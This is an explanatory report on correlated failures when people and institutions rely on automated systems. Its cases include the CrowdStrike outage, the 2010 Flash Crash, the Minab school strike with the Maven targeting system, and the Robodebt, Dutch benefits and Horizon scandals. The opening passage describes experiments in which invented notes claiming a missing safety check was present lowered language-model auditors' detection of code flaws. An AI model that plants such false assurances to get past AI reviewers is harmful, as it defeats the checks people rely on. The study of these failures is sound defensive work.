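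For some flawed functions, the researchers invented a note saying the missing safety check was present. This lowered the share of flaws the models detected by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. For some repaired functions, the researchers invented a note saying the check was missing. These false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

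The AI auditor may also miss a flaw that the analyser wrongly declares safe, even if the auditor would have caught it working alone. Unlike an alarm, which gives the auditor something to look for, an assurance of safety suggests that there is no need to look.

Telling the models to be suspicious of the notes did not reliably help. A separate step that checked each note against the code worked better. When the notes gave false assurances, this check raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points, but another model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant. The experiment covered isolated C and C++ functions, so the effect could differ for an auditor that can run the whole program.

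### Have AI errors spread to human forecasts?

People might provide the missing independence, but not if they consult the same models before deciding. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

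That figure probably overstates their shared faults, because unpredictable events create some correlation between any two forecasters' errors. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will match whichever way it lands, though neither has made a mistake.

Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted, but they also moved towards the truth as news came in. After accounting for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models.

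The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it would usually have missed a real effect of that size. It compared forecasts from before ChatGPT's release with the first ones made after 1 February 2023, when few people had much experience with it. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. The result doesn't show whether less expert people who have used AI for years now share the models' errors.

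The models may also have learned some of their biases from people. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters were already too confident or too doubtful about many of the same subjects as the models. This evidence is tentative because Spiro could compare only five subject categories. If the models did learn these biases from people, a human reviewer could share a model's mistake without ever having used the model.

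### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture extends the problem from one organisation's reviewers to decisions across a whole society. Someone wrongly rejected by one bank can normally try another, but if every bank uses the same model, the next one will probably make the same mistake.

Banks may use different models but train them on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows how this can lead them all to fail the same people. Suppose a group of creditworthy people makes up 1 in 1,000 applicants, and all the banks train on the same random sample of 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains nobody from the group, in which case every bank's model may reject its members. Training more models on the same records wouldn't solve this, but increasing the sample to 3,000 records would reduce the chance of missing the group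 to 5%.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. But not all of this exclusion is error, because even perfect recruiters would agree that some people don't suit a job.

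Peng and Garg argue that monoculture can benefit job applicants on average, because those who get offers get more of them and can choose. A shared system may also be better than what most organisations could build, and its supplier can repair every copy at once. The danger is that a fault can reach every copy before anyone can stop it.

Different brand names are weak evidence that two models will fail differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) studied 38 models and found that those whose writing shared more low-level patterns tended to make more of the same mistakes on unrelated tests. Similarity in the meaning of their answers did not by itself predict shared mistakes. The association with writing patterns was modest, so an organisation that wants independent models would still have to compare their actual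 errors.

### The CrowdStrike update

A single fault in ordinary software has already disabled many organisations at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update to Falcon, its program that watches for attacks on customers' computers, and crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Microsoft said this was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but many belonged to organisations that people depend on. Fortune (2024) reported that emergency lines went down, airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals delayed procedures.

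The faulty Falcon update was a file of matching rules, separate from Falcon's AI models. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the rules had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. In tests and early releases, the 21st field held a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. When one of the new rules required a real comparison in that field, the program tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

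CrowdStrike had several checks, but they missed the same error, which made this a common-cause failure. Its developers had used the wildcard in their automated tests, and its validation software was built on the assumption that the program would supply all 21 values.

The fault spread because CrowdStrike decided to send the update to customers without a staged release. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied on a test from March, the validator and the success of earlier updates. It already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind, but it did neither for rule updates, which were meant to respond quickly to new attacks.

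CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that could not fix machines that had already crashed. If it had first sent the update to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. However, waiting also leaves customers exposed to new attacks for longer. The company has since started releasing these updates in stages and given customers more control over them.

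ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports that the outage cost affected companies an estimated $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines, which says it lost about $500 million, is suing CrowdStrike. Shareholders also sued, alleging that the company had hidden inadequate testing. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed their case in January 2026 because they had not shown an intent to defraud. The ruling concerned what CrowdStrike told investors and did not establish that its testing had been adequate.

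### The market crash of 6 May 2010

In a monoculture, many systems share the same fault, but systems without a common fault can also fail together if they are tightly coupled, because trouble in one quickly reaches the next. The trading programs in the Flash Crash differed from one another, but each reacted to the others within moments. They too were ordinary software, following rules that people had written.

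A report by US regulators, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), traced the crash to a single large sale. At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous about a debt crisis in Greece, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts that track the US stock market. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed.

This rule created a feedback loop. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next, or 1,800 if the volume doubled. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding any lasting buyers. The selling program treated the higher volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales.

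The trader chose to use a program with no limit on price or time. The trader could have arranged a single private sale, hired an intermediary or managed the sale personally, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Posner notes in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* that a sale of this size, worth $4.1 billion, would usually take five hours. The program finished in 20 minutes. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares was down 9.1% from the start of the day.

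TraderPlanet reports that some shares briefly traded for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover afterward. Even a pause too short for most people to make a decision can loosen a tightly coupled system, because it interrupts the programs' reactions to one another.

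### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are tightly coupled, and their parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee or understand at the time. Perrow also argued that an organisation can't fully meet two conflicting requirements of running them. Tight coupling requires central control, so that everyone responds in the same way, while complexity requires local freedom, so that people on the spot can deal with surprises.

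Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, reply that these organisations run dangerous systems for years with very few serious accidents. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists their common features, including constant training, backup systems and a culture of watching for small problems. These organisations avoid Perrow's dilemma by sharing goals and standards across the organisation while letting the people closest to a problem make decisions.

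The two theories make different predictions about AI:

| Question | Normal accident theory | High-reliability research |
|---|---|---|
| What happens as AI takes on more tasks? | Accidents increase, because systems become harder to understand and react faster | Accidents depend on how well each organisation trains, monitors and learns |
| Do extra checks help? | Sometimes, but they can interact in new and dangerous ways | Yes, if people maintain them and take warnings seriously |
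| What should reduce harm most? | Simpler systems, slower reactions, or not using AI for the task | Practice, vigilance and authority for staff to stop the system |

The second Patriot shootdown in 2003 fits Perrow's warning about extra checks, because putting the launchers on standby as a precaution helped cause the accident. The Flash Crash fits his theory even better, because the selling program followed its rule and the damage came from its interaction with other programs. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the regulators' final findings to 30 September, almost five months after a crash that lasted minutes.

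The CrowdStrike failure is better evidence for the other side, because a more careful organisation could probably have kept the damage small without changing the technology. Engineers found and withdrew the faulty file in just over an hour, and the company already knew how to release software in stages.

Critics of Perrow also object that he calls accidents inevitable without saying when they will happen. An accident that happens once in 10,000 years hardly matters for a plant that will close in 40. AI weakens this objection, because the same system may run in thousands of places. If 10,000 sites each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident every year, and the accidents are independent, there will be about one a year on average. If all the sites share a single fault with the same odds, most years will pass without an accident, but when one happens it will affect all 10,000 sites at once.

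High-reliability research also has trouble accounting for change over time. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy discuss, try to reconcile the theories by describing how good organisations decline. A long run without accidents makes people complacent, and their daily practice drifts away from written procedures. When an emergency requires them to act together again, they are no longer ready. CrowdStrike's reliance on its earlier successful updates resembles this complacency, although the company's reports don't show that its staff had abandoned a stricter procedure.

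Language models share errors, which also weakens the backup systems that high-reliability organisations depend on. Staff need to learn how a system fails, which is difficult if failures are rare and the supplier keeps replacing the model. Researchers could compare the high-reliability theory with Perrow's by studying organisations that use the same AI for the same work. Large and lasting differences in their accident rates would support the high-reliability view, while similar rates among careful and careless organisations would support Perrow's.

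Even the best-run organisation controls only its own part of a larger system. During the flash crash of May 2010, no single firm managed all the trading programs, so no firm's training or safety culture could have governed how the programs reacted to one another. Similarly, when rival states' warning systems respond to each other's moves, no single state controls the whole interaction.

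## The Minab school strike, step by step

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school's land had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces, and the main US targeting database still classified the site as military. The target passed through software and several human reviews without anyone stopping it.

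The fullest account of what went wrong is a Bloomberg article, which the Los Angeles Times also ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry, who described many small failures rather than one disastrous decision.

Counts of the dead differ. In March, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175 people were killed, according to *Old intelligence and AI?* (The Independent, 2026). *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News) cites a higher figure from Iranian state media and a lower one from Amnesty International. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives one count from Minab's prosecutor and another from independent investigators. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight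 of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) gives the UN mission's figure.

| Who gave the figure | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 |
| UN mission | more than 150 | about 120 |
| Iran's UN ambassador | at least 175 | most of them |
| Iranian state media | at least 182 | at least 168 |

The prosecutor's total includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. These counts are not all independent, since the UN mission got its figure from Iranian officials. But even the lowest count is about three times the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's law, which is 50 deaths or serious injuries.

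### From naval base to school

In satellite images from 2013, the school building and the base are inside one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground, so anyone who looked could have found strong evidence of a school about eight years before the strike. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, but others came from local families, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had a website and had been visible online for years, as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports.

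The mistake is easier to understand because the school was next to a Guard base. Amnesty International found that guided weapons hit 12 other structures in the Guard compound as well as the school. A reviewer who checked only whether the Guard had a base there would have found one. To catch the error, the reviewer had to check what each building was for.

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, told Congress in May that the school was on an active Guard cruise missile base. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* contrasts this with a Drop Site News investigation, which found that the school had operated publicly as a civilian institution for more than a decade. Even if the base was active, that would not have made a separate school a lawful target.

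### The analyst's note and the outdated record

At least one US intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which planners use to choose targets. The official record stayed the same. Bloomberg reported this in June, and CNN gave a similar account in July.

Straight Arrow News, which summarises CNN's report, says the old intelligence came from two databases: the Modernized Integrated Database, an older Pentagon system, and the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, a newer platform that uses AI and will eventually replace it. An error in an old system can carry over to a new one if nobody corrects the record before copying it, though it is not known whether that happened here.

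Central Command created the strike coordinates using the outdated data, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) attributes this account to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry, who spoke to the New York Times. As in Kimberlee Williams's case, someone else had a warning that the decision-makers lacked, and in Minab that warning had existed for nearly seven years.

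CNN's sources described a second warning, which did reach the targeting systems. Flags marked some of the records on Iranian targets as outdated and in need of review. Three people familiar with the decisions said senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that doing so directly contributed to the strike on the school.

A flag like this is weaker evidence than the analyst's note, because it shows only that nobody has checked a record recently, not that the record is wrong. If hundreds of the records were flagged, the school would hardly have stood out, and commanders might have treated its flag as security analysts treat a routine false alarm. CNN's sources did not say how many records were flagged. But commanders could also have used the flags to decide which records to check first, and postponed the strikes on those targets.

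### More than 1,000 targets in days

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Guard's navy, which can disrupt shipping in the Persian Gulf, was high on Central Command's target list.

According to the New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before the operation, which left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. The military had reason to hurry, because a surprise attack on the first day could destroy missiles and ships before Iran used them. That reason applied much less to a building that had stood in the same place for years.

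### What Maven did

Planners entered the Minab site, with its old classification, into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. Maven, which combines data from many sources to help staff choose and rank targets, later listed the site as a recommended target for the first day. Staff used to spend hours preparing such lists. People involved in the inquiry said Maven had cut much of the work to several minutes.

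The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Bloomberg could not establish why the staff expected this.

If the officials are right, this was automation bias of the kind that leads to omission errors, because staff took the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound. The absence of an alert is evidence of that only if the system would probably have flagged a bad record. If Maven did not check whether records were out of date, it would have been no more likely to raise an alert for a school than for a real naval headquarters, so the lack of one should not have changed anyone's confidence in the record.

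A misunderstanding like this is hard to detect from inside the organisation. A planner may skip a check because they think the software does it, while the software's maker assumes the planner has done it, so both can believe the target was checked when it wasn't.

### The human reviews

The US military's "kill chain" has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. According to officials, confidence that the Minab site was military remained high at every stage. That confidence seems to have come from the same old record each time, which would make this a common-cause failure. For example, a lawyer can correctly conclude that a naval facility is a lawful target without noticing that the building is no longer one.

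Teams set up to prevent civilian harm might have asked a different question. The Biden administration built up these teams after a misidentification led to a drone strike that killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Their work included mapping where civilians were, assessing who might be present and suggesting less dangerous ways to strike. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

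About 200 people once worked on this mission. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team shrank from 10 people to one. Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a few of the positions to help with the Iran campaign.

Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such a review was not mandatory, but it had become routine in recent years. The officials attributed the lack of a review both to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations, so restoring the staff would not have been enough unless commanders also involved them.

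A full team would also have struggled with the volume. If the planning took five days and everyone worked 12 hours a day, ten people would have had about 36 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, and one person less than four. Thirty-six minutes may be enough to spot a soccer pitch and a separate entrance, but officials told Bloomberg it was unclear whether the team's checks would have raised doubts about the site. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year, but they were judging its effect across many operations.

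### The launch

The missiles struck between 10:30 and 11:30 on a Saturday morning, at the start of Iran's school week. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that the UN mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Two missiles hit the school a short time apart. The first struck the lower floor, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first strike.

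Two weapons experts identified the missile in a video of the attack as a Tomahawk, according to TIME (2026). A stray missile would not easily explain two hits on the centre of one building, so the weapons seem to have worked as intended. Their accuracy made the wrong classification deadlier, because a missile that missed by a few hundred metres might have killed fewer people.

### What the UN mission found

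The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its findings on 17 September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It also found that the school was the intended point of impact and was clearly identifiable as civilian, with no sign of military use. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

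The mission believed that US forces were reckless, not just careless, because they knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. This is hard to reconcile with the officials' account of high confidence at every stage, because someone who is sure that a building is military does not knowingly risk hitting a school. It fits better with CNN's report that commanders approved strikes despite warnings about old records. Both accounts could be true if the warnings reached senior commanders but not the lawyers and analysts below them.

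The two accounts also differ on why planners chose the site. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found US forces had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was there. The officials Bloomberg cited described an old facility on a list of naval targets. If the mission is right, someone had a recent reason to look closely at the site, which makes the failure to notice a school harder to excuse.

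Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. Without US cooperation, the mission inferred what US forces knew, and the Pentagon's records could support or weaken that inference.

### Which claims rest on documents

The Pentagon has not released its report. Its full investigation began in March. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been almost finished for several months. When Representative Thomas Massie cited the strike in articles of impeachment against Hegseth, the Pentagon was still saying its investigation was under way.

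The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility either. President Trump first suggested that Iran had hit the school, then said in July that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what happened. Cooper came closest to an admission on 19 May, when he said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

The evidence is much stronger for what happened on the ground than for what happened inside Central Command:

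| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The school was separate from the base years before the strike | Satellite images, including commercial ones |
| A Tomahawk hit the school | Video, missile fragments, experts' analysis and Cooper's statement |
| An analyst noticed the change in 2019 | Anonymous accounts given to Bloomberg; CNN reported a similar note |
| Commanders approved strikes despite flags on old records | Three anonymous sources who spoke to CNN |
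| Confidence stayed high at every stage | Anonymous officials who described the inquiry |
| Staff expected Maven to flag stale data | Anonymous officials who described the inquiry |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team went from 10 people to one | Anonymous and former staff, in separate reports by Bloomberg and ProPublica |
| Maven's software was not at fault | A statement by Palantir, which makes it |

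Human Rights Watch (2026) separately verified 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath, so the physical evidence does not depend on the Iranian government's word. There is no comparable evidence for the decisions that led to the strike. Bloomberg interviewed more than two dozen people, but those who described the inquiry said they were limited in what they could share. They may also have had reasons to blame the software, the staffing cuts or a rival office.

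### The dispute over the cause

Sources told the news site Semafor that people were to blame for the strike and that AI could have caught the error. Palantir also denies that its software was to blame. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that there is no evidence of a fault in the software and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. Officials cited by Bloomberg, however, listed overreliance on AI among several causes.

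These positions differ less than they seem to. Nobody has published evidence that Maven invented a target or misread an image of the school. The classification was wrong before it reached Maven, and officials say the military had failed to correct it. Palantir may well be right that the software was not at fault, if a fault means that it did something it was not designed to do.

But software can contribute to a disaster without malfunctioning. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data in Maven. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract terms. This resembles the second Patriot shootdown, where the officer's order had an unintended effect, partly because of the machine and partly because of what people believed about it.

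Palantir is well placed to correct such beliefs because several former senior military officials now work for the company. Some have high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters, where their job is to keep the software working. It is unclear whether anyone at the company knew what staff expected of Maven, and the answer would affect how much of the blame Palantir deserves.

A change Palantir made after the strike lends some support to Semafor's sources. The company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but nobody has published a test of how many bad targets it finds, or of whether it would have identified the school from the data available in February.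 Without access to the analyst's note or recent images, the function might have had nothing to compare the old record with.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who sees in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That description is only partly apt, because people reviewed the target and ordered the launch, and Cooper says that humans always make the final decision on what to strike. The danger in Minab was that several people had formal authority to stop the strike but apparently no independent information that would have led them to do so.

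### Would it have happened without AI?

The strike could have happened without AI. The wrong classification, the unconnected note and the demand for a huge first attack all came from people. Planners using paper lists would have started from the same record. The Guard's navy was a high priority, so its base in Minab might have been on even a much shorter list.

AI probably made a difference by letting a small staff prepare many targets in a short time, which left less scrutiny for each. Without Maven, Central Command would have needed more people, more time or fewer targets. More people might have included someone who looked at a recent image, and more time might have allowed a review of the flagged records. But even without Maven, commanders determined to strike 1,000 targets on the first day could have told an overworked staff to skip those checks.

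Maven may also have led some staff to assume, wrongly, that the software had checked for stale data. Without it, a planner would have known that a person had to do the check. The effect of this assumption is unclear because the anonymous accounts do not cover how many people made it or what they would otherwise have done.

People had already made the error. In the expected-harm formula, AI most plausibly raised N, the number of decisions, and m, the share of errors that reviewers miss. There is good evidence for a higher N, but the evidence for a higher m comes from a few officials' descriptions of a report that nobody outside the government has seen.

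### Which check could have stopped the strike?

Several checks might have worked, but some depended on others. If the 2019 note had been in the main database, a planner might have read it and removed the building from the list, which would have been the earliest and easiest correction. But commanders who were willing to ignore flags on old records might also have ignored the note, unless it changed the building's classification.

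A civilian-harm review had a better chance of finding the school, because its purpose was to look for civilians rather than confirm a military target. The review team would have needed enough staff and a role in the planning. An online search might also have found the school, but only if somebody already suspected it was there.

The most plausible single check is to have someone review recent images of every target with an outdated record before any strike on it. This review would not have relied on the old classification, and the signs of a school had been visible from above since 2018. It would also have been feasible. If each check took 10 minutes, reviewing all 1,000 targets would have taken about 167 hours, or one 12-hour day for 14 analysts. Reviewing only the flagged records would have taken less time.

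A serious objection to this choice is that imagery specialists are traditionally part of the process, so one of them may have looked at the site and still accepted it. Someone who has read that a building belongs to a naval base may take a soccer pitch for a place where sailors exercise. The analyst would do better to describe the building before seeing its classification, so that any disagreement between the description and the classification would show. An analyst apparently noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, which suggests that a careful person could have noticed it again.

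Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. An AI check that compares new images with old records could help planners recheck targets faster, but it could repeat their mistake if it relies on the same database they do.

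## How institutions keep wrong accusations alive

The missiles at Minab did their harm within minutes. A wrong output from a welfare or accounting system can do harm for years if the organisation that relies on it refuses to admit the error. In the expected-harm formula, this raises h, the average harm per missed error:

h = harm at the start + (harm per month × months until correction)

If a wrong debt costs someone A$200 at first and A$100 for each month it stands, correcting it after one month limits the harm to A$300. After three years, the same error has caused A$3,800 of harm. The actual harm can grow faster, because a person who can't pay may lose their home, and a refund can't undo a prison sentence.

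### Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and Horizon

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme compared the income that recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. According to Services Australia, the agency that now pays these benefits, it began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019.

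The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay everything they had received, often over small paperwork mistakes. From 2013, it used a risk-scoring model to help choose which applications staff should check.

In 1999, Britain's Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Bugs in Horizon sometimes made a branch appear to be short of money. The Post Office held postmasters, who run branches under contract, liable for the apparent shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), about 10,000 people are eligible for compensation. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted, of whom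 all but 50 to 60 were convicted and about 236 went to prison.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A fixed rule that averaged income | A machine-learning risk score, alongside strict recovery rules | Accounting software with bugs |
| Duration | 2015 to 2019 | Risk score from 2013; strict recovery until 2019 | Prosecutions by the Post Office from 2000 to 2013 |
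| People | About 381,000 due refunds | Tens of thousands of parents | About 10,000 eligible for compensation |
| Money | A$746 million in refunds and A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts | Demands often in the tens of thousands of euros; compensation of at least €30,000 per parent | £1.44 billion in compensation by January 2026 |
| Official finding | "Neither fair nor legal" | An "unprecedented injustice" | The Post Office "maintained the fiction" that its data was always accurate |

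Only the Dutch system used machine learning. Its model learned from past applications to estimate how likely a new one was to contain errors, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the applications with the highest scores went to an official, who was not told why they had scored highly. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

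Although the model's score helps explain who faced a check, people made the rule under which a missing receipt could leave a family with a ruinous debt. Officials read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they could not prove they had paid their own small share of the childcare costs. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Some of the worst-affected families had also come under suspicion because human investigators were looking into their childminding agency.

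### How averaging invented a debt

Robodebt's central error was a simple arithmetic mistake. Suppose a student earns nothing in the first half of the year and correctly receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The student then leaves the benefit for a job and earns A$26,000 by the end of the year. The employer reports only the annual total, without the dates of the work. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200 a fortnight.

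| Each fortnight on the benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$100 |
| Benefit received | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the invented overpayment comes to A$5,200, and a 10% penalty brings it to A$5,720. The student owes nothing, but averaging has counted income from months when they needed no support as income in months when they did.

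Income averaging works for people whose earnings are steady, but The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that many recipients don't work standard hours, and that students' academic year doesn't match the tax year. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone on the benefit all year who earns A$0 and A$400 in alternate fortnights should lose A$100 of it in each fortnight they work, but their average income is A$200 a fortnight, so averaging would deduct nothing.

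The Australian government had long compared the two sets of records. Before Robodebt, a mismatch prompted an officer to investigate, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the official inquiry's overview. Officers handled about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 mismatches and automatically apply averaging whenever a recipient failed to explain one. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through its online system had debts based on averaging.

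### The output becomes an official record

Once a figure enters an official record, the people who handle it later tend to treat it as a fact. When the figure comes from a computer, this is a form of automation bias. The law supported that bias in the Horizon cases, because English courts at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Prosecutors used Horizon's data to prove both that money was missing and that only dishonesty could explain the loss.

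Deference to the machine explains the behaviour of outsiders better than that of the organisation's own managers. The Horizon inquiry found that some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew before the system's launch that it could produce false losses. It also found that a number of senior Post Office employees knew this or should have known it. A juror who trusted the figures may have made an honest mistake, but deference alone does not explain why a manager who knew about the bugs would still call the figures reliable.

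### The accused has to disprove it

Normally, whoever claims that a debt or crime exists has to prove it. All three systems reversed this burden of proof in practice. Robodebt asked recipients to explain their earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the department itself had the power to demand the missing records.

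Postmasters had to explain losses created by software they could not inspect. Dutch parents had to document every payment, and the tax authority denied ordinary repayment plans to those it accused of intent or gross negligence. People wrongly arrested after face matches also had to show that they had been somewhere else.

When people must prove their innocence, their silence counts as evidence of guilt. In Robodebt's pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. Many of the others had moved house or no longer checked an old government account, though some may have had something to hide. An innocent person who never saw the letter would get the same result as a guilty person who ignored it. The department also left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

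Confirmation bias makes a debt produced by averaging look like proof that the recipient failed to report income. Later legal advice within the department seems to have made this assumption, which the royal commission called extraordinary because the debt itself was in doubt. The commission also criticised the belief that hundreds of thousands of mismatches must mean large unpaid debts. Officers had already reviewed the most promising files from those years, so the remaining ones probably contained less to recover.

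### Complaints arrive one at a time

An organisation that deals with each complaint separately can correct many errors without finding their common cause. Some Australians appealed to a tribunal, whose members repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department complied with each ruling but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn about them.

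The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the department did not appeal these rulings to a higher level of the tribunal. Another 114 decisions favoured the department by accepting averaging, but the commission found that they were made without considering the laws that might make it unlawful.

The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission she had not read a key ruling from 2017. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is only about 33 each, but reading them would not have been enough, because somebody also had to be responsible for noticing that many described the same fault.

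The total number of accusations can reveal a problem that is not visible in any single case. Suppose a company with 10,000 branches usually catches five thieves a year, then appears to catch 50 in the first year of a new accounting system. Each case might look like theft, but the increase suggests that the system is either reporting false losses or exposing thefts the old one missed. The jump alone doesn't show which, so the company has good reason to test the software before prosecuting anyone.

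Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived, and many later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else had the problem. They formed a campaign group in 2009, and about 555 of them eventually sued the Post Office jointly. In 2019, the judge accepted their main arguments. In the Netherlands, the lawyer Eva González Pérez could see a pattern because she represented many parents who had used the same childminding agency.

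### Managers overrule or mislead the doubters

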